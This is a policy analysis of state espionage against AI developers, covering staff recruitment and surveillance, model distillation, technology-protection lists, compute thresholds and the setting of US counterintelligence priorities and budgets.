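Hackers can attack a company without knowing anyone who works there. They often begin with phishing, sending messages that trick people into opening a harmful file or giving up a password. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that a suspected China-based group had tried this on its staff and failed. Russia also uses hacking. In a case not specific to AI, US prosecutors have charged a Russian national, Denis Obrezko, in connection with a Kremlin-linked group's attacks on at least 11 American companies, according to CyberScoop's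 *Russian national charged in connection with Void Blizzard espionage campaign*.

Insiders already have the access that hackers try to gain. A service can recruit an employee or get its own candidate hired. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that states are using both methods against American AI developers, including deceptive applications for remote jobs. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic told investors before its November 2026 stock-market listing that it had been a target of people "seeking employment under false identities". The company also warned that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join.

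Before approaching employees, a service needs to know who they are and what might influence them. In November 2026 US prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a Russian, with acting as an agent of Moscow in an operation against employees of an American defence technology company. The indictment does not name the company, but *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies it as Palantir, a data-analysis and AI company. The handlers who recruited D'iu through Telegram allegedly sent him "target packages" on particular employees, with their addresses, relatives, careers and personal weaknesses. He photographed laptop screens in cafés and carried Wi-Fi equipment that the handlers could operate remotely to collect data from employees nearby. He received three payments of $15,000 in cash.

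The Palantir case may have had little to do with acquiring AI. The Moscow Times (2026), in *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as 'Foreign Agent'*, reports that D'iu told investigators his handlers had chosen the company because it was helping Ukraine, and that prosecutors called the affair a "state-sponsored operation to target and harass employees". A profile of someone's family and weaknesses can be used to intimidate them as well as to recruit them. The charges are still allegations, and when police first contacted D'iu about a woman he had followed for nearly 30 miles, he said he had wanted to ask her on a date.

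Conferences are a more ordinary way to meet experts. The VPK identified at least 35 scientific conferences as potential sources, and the Pentagon concluded that Soviet collectors planned their attendance carefully. In April 2018, a Chinese association that worked under the state agency for recruiting foreign experts had scouts at an AI trade fair in Japan, according to Hannas and Chang. Recruiters can also approach experts online at lower cost. In April 2019, a network of Chinese-American professors advertised for experts to join projects in the Chinese city of Pinghu, including some in AI and robotics.

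Investors can gain access to a company's technology by buying a stake in it or setting up a joint venture. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that Chinese diplomats recommended the Belgian chip-equipment supplier Leuven Instruments in January 2016, and that within a year it had founded a joint venture with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. That deal was made openly, whereas a front company hides the real buyer. The clearest documented example of a front company is still Soviet. According to Weiss, Line X once set up a dummy corporation to buy a single embargoed computer, but American officials intercepted the container and filled it with sandbags.

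Research partnerships are the hardest channel to judge because both sides expect to learn something. In 2018, Microsoft announced a joint AI innovation centre in Shanghai with the Chinese company INESA. Hannas and Chang regard such centres as a way to access AI research, but know of no way to measure which country gains more.

| Channel | Dated case | Tie to a state | What the collector obtained |
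|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | 2024: phishing of OpenAI staff | OpenAI suspected a China-based group | Nothing, by OpenAI's account |
| False job applicants | 2026: Anthropic's warning to investors | No state named | Not disclosed |
| Surveillance of staff | 2026: Palantir employees | Prosecutors allege Russian recruitment, direction and funding | Court filings do not say |
| Conferences | April 2018: AI trade fair in Japan | Scouts' association worked under a Chinese state agency | Unknown |
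| Online approaches | April 2019: notice seeking AI experts | Recruitment for a Chinese city | Unknown |
| Investment | 2016: Leuven Instruments | Chinese diplomats recommended it; a state institute was co-founder | A lawful joint venture |
| Research partnerships | 2018: Microsoft and INESA | Hannas and Chang link the centre to state-run science parks | Unknown; both sides may gain |

### Separating states from individuals

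The strongest evidence of state involvement is an order or a payment from an intelligence service. Prosecutors allege both in the Palantir case. In a 2025 case unrelated to AI, the U.S. Department of Justice similarly charged two Chinese nationals with carrying out tasks for the Ministry of State Security.

Many technology cases involve a weaker claim than that a foreign government ordered the collection. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models through disguised accounts, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*). A jury convicted the former Google engineer Leon Ding of economic espionage, which requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the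 government asked for the theft.

Other defendants face charges that don't require prosecutors to prove a foreign state was involved. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) used the ordinary trade-secrets statute to charge several Silicon Valley engineers with stealing from leading technology companies. That statute also covers theft for a domestic competitor. The department's national security prosecutors are handling the case, but that does not establish that a foreign government was behind the alleged theft.

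Nationality is poor evidence of whether someone is a spy. Hannas and Chang found that Chinese professional associations abroad vary widely in how closely they identify with Beijing, and many are loose professional guilds. A company that watched only its Soviet-born staff would have missed William Bell, an American radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft who spied for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981. The Pentagon estimated that he saved the Soviets about five years of work.

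### The public record on stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The leaks of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model are consistent with this if a leak by someone with authorised access does not count as theft. The report mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

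The main accusations of 2026 concern other kinds of collection, and none is a confirmed theft of model weights. The September advisory is about distillation, the Palantir charges describe surveillance, and a recording device found in an OpenAI meeting room raised the possibility that conversations had been stolen.

A competent thief might leave no public trace. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a government that does notice may keep quiet to protect its source. A similar problem arose in the 1970s, when Weiss and a few colleagues correctly suspected a coordinated Soviet programme and intelligence officials replied that there was "no evidence". At the time, the United States had no collection requirements on the subject and few sources, if any.

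The comparison is limited because companies, the FBI and journalists are now looking for theft from AI laboratories, so a lack of confirmed cases means more than it did when nobody was looking. It makes frequent, careless theft of weights unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a single successful theft by a well-resourced service.

### Beijing's accusation against the United States

China accuses the United States of the same conduct. On 9 December 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said US intelligence agencies had treated competition as a security issue and "stolen trade secrets from other countries" (Stan, 2026, *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*). She was responding to a report that the CIA was briefing American AI companies on China's progress and on which US technologies Chinese services were targeting. She did not identify a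 particular theft in the quoted remarks.

In May 2023, Chinese state television accused Western countries of using Capvision, a consultancy that connects clients with paid experts, to steal "intelligence information" in key industries, according to CNA, an American research organisation. State media also alleged that Capvision had offered money to Communist Party officials working in defence and science. Businesses routinely pay experts for an hour's conversation, and an intelligence service could use the same arrangement to approach someone with secrets.

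The report about the CIA, if accurate, implies that the United States collects secret intelligence on Chinese AI. It does not show that American agencies steal Chinese companies' methods and hand them to competitors, which is the more serious part of Beijing's accusation.

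## How states draw up lists of AI technology to protect

The Soviet commission gave its collectors a list of what to obtain, and governments that want to keep technology at home write lists too. A protected technology list officially names technologies that trigger controls, reviews or security advice. Its wording often has to be more exact than a collector's list, because a company that misreads an export rule can end up in court, while a collector who doesn't understand a request can ask the engineer who made it.

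In South Korea, for example, the industry ministry designates "national core technologies", which the legal publisher asialaw describes as those that could harm national security and the economy if they leaked abroad. A protection committee considers additions, removals and changes of wording. One meeting dealt with 31 technologies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The 49th Industrial Technology Protection Committee Meeting Held*. The July 2024 revision added four technologies, removed three and changed the criteria for 24, leaving 76 on the list, according to the same newspaper's *New Designation of 'National Core Technologies'*. An inspector with some engineering help could recognise one of the new entries, a rubber-based device that shields nuclear plants from earthquakes.

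A South Korean company that developed a listed core technology with state money needs government approval to export it, and other owners must report the export. The system used to depend heavily on companies recognising that they owned something on the list. Under amendments passed in December 2024, officials can order a company to undergo an assessment, and holders of core technology must register, according to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*. The ministry also encourages companies to come forward by letting them apply to have their work certified as an "advanced technology", a separate category that brings tax reductions, cash grants and legal protection. The law firm Shin & Kim says the ministry revises that category every two or three years, which is a long interval given how quickly AI changes.

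South Korea's science ministry has selected AI as one of 12 "national strategic technologies", according to Financial News' *Ministry of Science and ICT to Refine '12 National Strategic Technologies'* (2025). AI is not one of the 13 fields on the country's 2024 core list. The strategic list mainly guides research support, so South Korea can promote an AI technology without restricting its export.

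### What each government means by AI

| List and version | How it describes AI | What listing triggers |
|---|---|---|
| United States: critical and emerging technologies, August 2026 | 12 subfields, from foundation models to swarms | Research priority and technology plans |
| Britain: 17 sensitive sectors, in force since January 2022 | Software that perceives, interprets and decides, if used for certain purposes | Government approval before a takeover |
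| South Korea: national core technologies, July 2024 | No AI field | Approval or reporting of exports |
| Japan: specified critical technologies, 2022 | "AI and machine learning", one of 20 fields | State research money, with secrecy duties |
| Taiwan: national core key technologies, December 2023 | No AI heading, but includes advanced chipmaking | Longer prison terms for theft |
| European Union: critical technology areas, October 2023 | One of ten areas, with examples such as language processing | Joint risk assessment |
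| China: prohibited and restricted exports, July 2025 | Functions such as speech recognition and personalised recommendation | Export licence |

The American list is an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). It has 14 areas and 87 subfields, and its AI entries include "planning, reasoning, and decision-making". That phrase is too broad for an inspector to apply, since it covers even a chess program. The vagueness does little harm because the list is mainly a guide to which research agencies should support and which technologies need a detailed plan.

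The stricter American rules depend on other lists. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and the law requires buyers to notify it of certain deals involving "critical technologies". The law defines these technologies largely by reference to the export-control lists, so an AI company can work in a field the White House calls critical even though its model weights fall outside the legal definition. The strategy includes a commitment to seek a wider definition in consultation with Congress.

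Britain's National Security and Investment Act covers companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking people or things, for advanced robotics or for cybersecurity. An investor who wants more than 25% of such a company must get the government's approval first, and a deal completed without it is legally void. The definition is based on what the AI is for, so it fits a maker of facial-recognition software better than the developer of a general model that can do all three jobs and many others.

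The UK government has proposed a new definition that includes developing systems that create or improve AI capabilities. Some companies and lawyers feared the definition would cover routine business, according to the government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). Ministers agreed to focus it on companies that create or modify AI systems and to exclude those that only use licensed ones. Some respondents also asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the announced changes do not include one. The revisions still needed secondary legislation in late September 2026, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*.

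An over-broad definition mostly creates paperwork for companies. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reports that officials cleared 95.6% of the notifications they reviewed in 2025–26 without further action. They examined the remaining 4.4% of 1,220, or about 54 deals across all sectors, more closely. RUSI counts nine final orders that year, only one of which blocked a transaction.

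China's commerce ministry added its main AI entries to its list of restricted technologies in August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell its video app TikTok. One entry covered the technology for recommending content to individual users, which is central to TikTok. This gave Beijing a say in any sale, because a Chinese exporter of restricted technology needs preliminary approval before serious negotiations begin, and then a licence. Later revisions added rare-earth and battery technologies. The AI entries describe functions rather than model weights, so it is unclear how well they apply to modern general-purpose models. *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reports that rules issued in mid-2026 also let authorities influence flows of capital and people across the border.

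Taiwan's list is more precise, partly because it concentrates on things Taiwan makes. One entry covers chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres or finer, a boundary the industry understands. People who steal a listed technology for China can face five to 12 years in prison, and those who work on one can face travel restrictions. In Japan, officials and companies can share sensitive information about listed research in councils whose members face criminal penalties for leaking it.

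The European Commission chose its ten technology areas by asking whether a technology was transformative, whether civilian work on it could contribute to military programmes and whether governments could use the technology to violate human rights. In 2023, the Commission recommended that member states assess the risks together, but it imposed no controls on companies. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to require every member state to screen foreign investment in some sensitive fields, including AI.

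A list can also lead only to advice. In 2021 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center named AI, autonomous systems, the bioeconomy, quantum technology and semiconductors as its priorities for helping industry, according to Defense Daily's *ODNI Outlines Counter-Intel Priority Technology Areas For Industry*. Such headings are specific enough for deciding whom to brief but too broad for deciding who needs a licence.

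### Counting operations as a stand-in for danger

A licensing rule needs a test that gives the same result no matter who applies it. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, used the number of operations in a model's training as a proxy for its dangerous abilities. Its rule controlled the export of closed weights, which are weights a developer keeps private, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces the agency's reasoning that advanced models might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction or support powerful cyberattacks.

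Training a conventional model takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion fragments, takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or just over 10²⁶ operations. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins but can test the model's abilities only afterwards. An inspector who finds the finished file can count the weights but can't tell how much text was used to train them, so the rule relied heavily on developers' records. Companies could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains.

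The threshold could also rise, because the rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. The exemption made some sense, since there is little to gain from guarding a model worse than one anyone can download. But the rule compared the computing used in training rather than the models' abilities, so an enormous but inefficient published model could have exempted a better closed one.

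The weights control never took practical effect. BIS began rescinding the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, and promised a replacement, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025). Commerce did not formally repeal the rule until late 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

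By then the threshold itself looked doubtful. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes the second phase of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded the threshold. If they did, the rule would have covered the models most worth stealing but still left out several leading ones.

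Algorithmic progress explains much of this. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that required 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 required about 1.2 × 10²⁵ by December 2026. At the sixfold rate Ho and colleagues estimated, it required about 3 × 10²⁴. Both rates are uncertain, but either would make a fixed threshold badly out of date within two years.

A model's design also affects whether it reaches the threshold. Many developers build sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each fragment of text. Training a sparse model that has a trillion weights and uses 50 billion of them at a time on 30 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the threshold, although the model's weight file is as large as the conventional model's. A distilled model can fall even further below the threshold if officials count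 only its own training and leave out the operations its developer used to train the model it copied.

The threshold also covers only model weights. A training method short enough to state in one sentence has no operation count, and neither does a chip design or a newly discovered flaw in encryption. The threshold does not cover remote use of a model either, because remote users never receive the weights.

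Lowering the threshold would create the opposite problem by covering too many models. Even a fixed threshold covers more models every year as developers spend more on computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it reduces the paperwork but leaves out more of the efficient models that Kaplan described.

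The American government still uses operation counts in its outbound-investment rules, in force since January 2025. These ban Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and require notice above 10²³. Lower thresholds apply to some specialised systems. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) proposes new rules that would continue to ban investment in some technologies and require notice for others, with comments due by 7 December. A threshold can be cruder for investment than for exports, since an investor who has to file a notice loses much less than a developer who cannot send its own model abroad.

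Pretraining loss is another possible measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as one basis for limits on how fast laboratories advance, not for protection lists. A list based on loss would reflect efficient training methods that an operation count misses, but not what models learn in the second phase of training, which includes much of what makes them useful for programming or science. A direct test of abilities, like the NSA's classified hacking test, avoids that problem but covers only the abilities officials thought to test.

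Chips are easier to list because an inspector can identify a chip and look up its speed. But the rules become vague when they cover how chips are used. For example, a November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

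### Naming models one by one

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic named two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, instead of defining the technology it covered. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce probably could not follow the usual practice of classifying the models under an entry on the export-control list, because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created the entry. In its letter to Anthropic, Commerce instead cited a provision on military-intelligence uses in particular countries, even though the ban covered every foreign national. Commerce did not say in the letter which military uses the models enabled.

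Naming a model makes it clear which model the government means, but not which transactions the government may control. The essay argues that a company has not "released" its technology to a user who only sends questions and receives answers, because that user never sees the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that users can distil the model from its answers. The essay answers that export rules don't treat the release of ordinary finished software to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. This comparison is a fair objection to the legal theory, but it understates the threat from distillation on an industrial scale.

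The government ended the control on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). A public list at least lets every company know the rules in advance, whereas officials send a private letter to only one company and may have to write another when it releases a new model.

### Noticing a start-up in time, and keeping the list short

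Feith complains that the US government fails to notice start-ups that are not yet on any list. A company crosses what he calls the "counterintelligence threshold" when it becomes worth spying on, perhaps because a prototype starts to work or the armed forces come to depend on its satellites. He wants the intelligence agencies to lead a formal effort, with the FBI and several departments, to identify companies that have crossed the threshold and work out how China is targeting them.

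Feith describes a real gap. Officials can put AI on a technology list without knowing that a particular 12-person company has just found a much cheaper way to train models. South Korea's power to order an assessment helps only if the technology is already listed and officials already suspect that the company has it. Feith says companies should get more help when they cross "identifiable thresholds", but he doesn't identify any in his testimony. A first defence contract is easy to spot but, by his account, often comes too late. An earlier signal, such as a jump in test results, would produce more false alarms. He would also include companies working on fusion, biotechnology, advanced materials and fields whose importance "may not yet be apparent", so almost any ambitious technology company could qualify.

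The case for a much shorter list dates from the Cold War. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, examined whether open science was helping the Soviet military. The panel found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology, but that universities and open scientific exchange accounted for very little of the damage. It recommended tall fences around narrow areas. Universities should face restrictions on unclassified research only if the technology met all four of these conditions:

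- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or other friendly sources protected it equally well.

Soviet records published three years later gave the panel some support, because they showed that open and academic contacts had supplied very little of the most significant material.

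In 1985 President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) said that the products of federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government should classify the work, so that researchers knew whether it was restricted. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and excluded proprietary research and industrial development.

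The directive therefore does not protect most of what a frontier AI company keeps secret. The Corson panel also wrote its four conditions for universities, but they are useful for checking any list. The weights of a leading closed model could plausibly meet all four. A training method may not meet the last one if Chinese researchers have already found an equivalent. A start-up's fusion breakthrough, one of Feith's examples of a company crossing the threshold, would probably not meet the third because a working power plant is years away.

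The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the panel was setting limits on restrictions and Feith's first step is an offer of help. An FBI briefing takes an afternoon of a start-up's time, so officials can offer it widely, even if many of the companies turn out not to matter. A licence requirement can make a company lose its foreign customers, and a control on research can stop scientists from publishing. For those measures, officials would do better to follow the panel and require that every condition be met, even though a short list will sometimes miss an important company.

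## How counterintelligence priorities are set

A list of protected technologies shows companies what a government values, but it doesn't assign agents to protect them. To put an FBI agent in San Francisco on AI cases, someone also has to decide what that agent will stop doing. In the United States, that decision is the last step in a process that begins with a written assessment of foreign spying, and each step is supposed to guide the next.

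| Step | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Agencies' reporting and companies' views | The NCSC drafts, the president endorses | An account of who threatens what |
| Counterintelligence strategy | The assessment and national security policy | The NCSC drafts, the president approves | Goals for about three years |
| Intelligence priorities | The president's list of concerns | The Director of National Intelligence | A classified ranking of what to collect |
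| Budgets | Agencies' requests | The White House, then Congress | Money and positions |
| FBI field offices | Headquarters' priorities and local threats | The FBI director and office heads | Agents assigned to cases |

### The assessment and the strategy

Under the Counterintelligence Enhancement Act of 2002, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) consults agencies and companies to produce the National Threat Identification and Prioritization Assessment, then bases the National Counterintelligence Strategy on it. The law also lets the NCSC set priorities for investigations but prohibits it from conducting any.

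President Biden endorsed the assessment behind the current strategy on 17 October 2022, and ODNI published the strategy with his letter of 1 August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT six weeks after the endorsement. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as RAND estimated, it fell to about a sixth between the endorsement and the letter. The strategy is meant to last until August 2027. Its drafters also considered newer threats, so they could correct for some of the delay between the assessment and publication. However, they aligned its goals with a national security strategy that the Trump administration replaced in 2025.

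The US government included AI in its counterintelligence priorities early, but not very precisely. In 2021, the NCSC named AI as one of five priority sectors, but that choice guided only its outreach to industry. One of the nine goals in the 2024 strategy is to protect critical technology and economic security. Others include protecting elections, infrastructure, supply chains and foreign dissidents living in the United States, so an agency could follow the strategy and do very little for AI companies.

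### Deciding what to collect

Counterintelligence officers need to know what foreign services are planning, and much of that information has to come from American spying abroad. The National Intelligence Priorities Framework determines how much effort goes into collecting it. The president states broad priorities, and the Director of National Intelligence turns them into a ranking that the CIA, the NSA and other agencies use to direct their collectors. If finding out what China's intelligence services want to collect on AI ranks high, a CIA officer with a source in the Ministry of State Security will ask about it. Otherwise, the US government may learn what the ministry wants only from companies it has already stolen from.

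Biden tried to change the ranking with a national security memorandum on AI, issued on 24 October 2024. It gave White House staff and ODNI 90 days to review the framework and recommend ways to better detect foreign intelligence threats to American AI and chipmaking. Agencies had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and work out how foreigners might compromise them. The first deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump took office. On his first day, Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum, and he soon ordered a review of everything officials had done under that order. These actions did not by themselves cancel the memorandum, but agencies had little reason to finish a previous president's tasks. Any changes they made to the framework would be classified.

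Congress can also request priorities, though its requests are not necessarily binding. Section 607 of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), makes a non-binding request that the Director of National Intelligence make foreign online-scam groups a priority in the framework, and names eight of them. In support, the committee cites an FBI figure of at least $7.6 billion stolen from Americans in 2025. Advocates for AI companies are at a disadvantage when threats are compared, because no theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed and they have no similar figure to cite.

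Other official documents discuss AI but give counterintelligence agencies few tasks. ODNI's Annual Threat Assessment, most recently issued in March 2026, informs Congress about all kinds of threats but assigns no work. The White House science and technology strategy of August 2026 makes AI and autonomy one of three priorities for military superiority, alongside undersea and space technology. It also promises more counterintelligence support for "governmental and non-governmental research centers", but names no agency or deadline. An investor-funded AI company might qualify as one of these centres, although the surrounding measures mostly concern federally funded research.

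The same strategy is much more specific about quantum technology. The FBI leads a team of quantum experts and security officials from several agencies that tailors protection and outreach to that field. AI companies have no equivalent team, even though AI ranks at least as high among the White House's priorities.

### Paying for the priorities

The government requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Nearly all of the budget's details are classified, so the public cannot see how much goes to counterintelligence. The NCSC is supposed to coordinate agencies' counterintelligence budgets, but it cannot move their money.

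The FBI publishes more about its spending, but not enough to show how much goes to counterintelligence. Its fiscal 2027 request combines counterterrorism and counterintelligence in one line, with roughly $4.4 billion and 13,300 positions before the expansion the bureau was seeking. The bureau could move staff from counterintelligence to counterterrorism without changing either number.

The FBI's plans for its overall size have also reversed. For fiscal 2026, the FBI proposed a budget with 1,830 fewer positions than the year before. In May 2026, its director, Kash Patel, asked Congress for about 3,200 more positions as part of a $12.53 billion request for fiscal 2027 (Patel, 2026). The 2024 counterintelligence strategy was in effect for both years, so it does not explain the reversal.

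FBI headquarters and field offices have used a process called Threat Review and Prioritization. Headquarters divisions score threats by the harm they could do and how well the FBI is containing them, and each field office then ranks the threats in its own area. Local ranking makes sense for AI, since many of the leading companies are around San Francisco. But in 2016 the Justice Department's inspector general found the scoring subjective and open to interpretation. That audit concerned hacking, where the FBI had plenty of cases to count, and the theft of a research idea is even harder to score when nobody has noticed it.

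Congress sometimes bypasses most of the chain. In the *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal 2026, the House and Senate intelligence committees gave the FBI's counterintelligence division 60 days to assess the risks to commercial spaceports. The division had to send the result to the spaceports' leaders and to every field office with a federally licensed spaceport in its area. Lawmakers could write a similar order for AI laboratories, which are also few and easy to find.

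### FBI agents on immigration work

The president's immigration policy, rather than a counterintelligence assessment, caused the biggest recent change in what FBI staff do. The Intercept's *FBI Redirected a Quarter of Staff to Target Immigrants* (2026) reports, from bureau records, that 279 FBI employees were working on immigration before Trump took office in January 2025. By September there were more than 6,500, out of a total staff of about 38,000. Reading this figure as full-time work would overstate the diversion. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who criticised the policy, described these employees as spending at least an hour of their day on immigration.

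Immigration and Customs Enforcement disclosed that 2,840 of the FBI's 13,700 special agents, about one in five, were being redirected to its operations. Axios' *FBI reassigns nearly one-quarter of agents to help ICE* (2025) gives a slightly higher share, based on FBI data obtained by The Washington Post. In June 2025 the bureau was planning to return potentially thousands of agents to cyber and counterterrorism work, according to *FBI plans to shift agents from immigration enforcement to counterterrorism* (Faulders, Levine and colleagues, 2025). Whatever came of the plan, more FBI employees were doing immigration work in September than in May.

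None of these figures shows how many counterintelligence specialists moved. The best evidence comes from former agents, who told The Bulwark that experts on China, Russia and Iran were regularly rotating onto immigration cases. Rotation can do more damage than the hours suggest, because an agent who is away for a month may lose touch with a source or miss a meeting between a suspect and a handler.

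In early 2026 the FBI also fired agents and support staff from CI-12, a squad that worked on counterintelligence cases around the world, including some involving Iran, according to CBS News' *FBI agents Patel fired worked in counterintel, including on cases involving Iran*. A bureau spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the FBI "maintains a robust counterintelligence operation" and had made 35% more counterintelligence arrests in 2025. Congresswoman Grace Meng called that reply inadequate and asked how counterintelligence staffing had changed since January 2025 (Meng, 2026).

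The increase in arrests is evidence against the claim that FBI counterintelligence has collapsed, but it is a poor measure of whether the bureau is keeping up with foreign spies. Espionage investigations can take years, so some of the 2025 arrests probably rest on work agents did before the reassignments. Watching a spy instead of arresting him also lowers the count, even when it is the better decision. The staffing numbers Meng requested would be more useful evidence.

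### A centre without command

In September 2022, the Senate Intelligence Committee published a study of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC). It found that the centre lacked a clear mission and sufficient powers and resources, and that officials disagreed about what counterintelligence included. Foreign services had widened their targets to companies, universities and civilian departments, but the government had not organised itself to protect them. Given the centre's limited powers, even a strategy that put AI first would not bind the FBI, the CIA or the Pentagon.

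The centre has since shrunk. In September 2025, Government Executive's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) reported that the NCSC had gone from five directors to one and expected severe budget cuts, citing current and former officials, most of them unnamed. ODNI did not respond. The officials said the administration could not formally close the centre without Congress but could leave it with little to do. One said an acquaintance had called the FBI about a counterintelligence case and learned that the whole office was out patrolling Washington. That story is second-hand, but it illustrates a practical problem with the reassignments, since a company that notices a suspicious approach needs someone to report it to.

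At the House Intelligence Committee's hearing on 21 July 2026, witnesses described a similar gap between private targets and government protection. Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to the Biden White House, said foreign intelligence services now had a broader range of targets, especially private companies. Frank Cilluffo said the question was "who holds the keys right now", and that the answer would not be government alone. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said many US states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying, Defense One reported. This weakness matters if the federal government expects state officials to help smaller AI companies.

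### The House plan and what Congress enacted

The House Intelligence Committee's answer was to give the centre command. Its reform bill, the SECURE Act, formed part of the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The bill would turn the NCSC into a National Counterintelligence Center whose director, subject to Senate confirmation, could do the following:

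- order an intelligence agency to carry out a counterintelligence activity, or require it to get the director's agreement first;
- see all counterintelligence information held by the agencies, including investigative files;
- set the budget for a new National Counterintelligence Program, after consulting the agencies.

The FBI would also have to tell the centre promptly about every new counterintelligence investigation and any planned arrest. In the earlier example of the engineer who copies a model, the FBI would no longer be alone in debating whether to arrest him or follow his contact. The attorney general would keep the power to prosecute.

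The bill would do more to fix the lack of command than to speed up the work. The new director would have to produce an assessment and a strategy at least once every three years, so the pace could stay as slow as it is now. But the bill also requires a plan for carrying out each strategy and another for measuring whether it worked, which would make it harder for an agency to endorse protecting AI and then do nothing.

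There is also a serious objection to giving ODNI this much power: the House plan would let an intelligence official direct sensitive activities inside the United States, and Americans have long kept domestic policing separate from the agencies that spy abroad. By contrast, Section 308 of the Senate's bill would state that the Director of National Intelligence has no police or law enforcement powers and no "internal security functions".

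Congress left the SECURE Act out of the final *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Lawmakers instead asked ODNI for a plan to reach its proper staffing level and removed the director's authority to create new national intelligence centres. The law also includes sections on AI security guidance and on sharing intelligence about emerging technologies, but neither creates the unified command the House committee wanted.

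In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a more modest bill for the next fiscal year. It would improve training for counterintelligence staff, evaluate existing programmes and give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center a larger statutory role. It would also require the FBI to show its spending on counterterrorism and counterintelligence separately. This requirement would cost little and would let Congress see whether a promised priority had received any money.

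### The Senate's new offices

S. 4615, which the Senate committee reported in May 2026, would strengthen counterintelligence inside two departments whose decisions affect AI companies, rather than put one official in command. Section 505 would establish an Office of Counterintelligence at the Treasury, which leads reviews of foreign investment. The office seems to exist already, since the committees' statement on the previous year's act includes instructions for its head, so the section would mainly give it a firmer legal basis.

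Section 606 would create an office at the Commerce Department, which runs export controls. The Director of National Intelligence would appoint its head, who would advise the commerce secretary, pass on threat information without delay and help the department defend itself. The office would also set up ways for Commerce's technical experts, including those without security clearances, to share what they know with intelligence agencies. That could be valuable for AI, because an export official may understand a chip or a model better than an intelligence officer does.

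Both offices would protect departments, not AI laboratories. They could still help the laboratories indirectly, since a foreign service that penetrates Treasury or Commerce might read what companies have told the government in confidence about their technology. Section 701 separately covers sharing threat information with industry.

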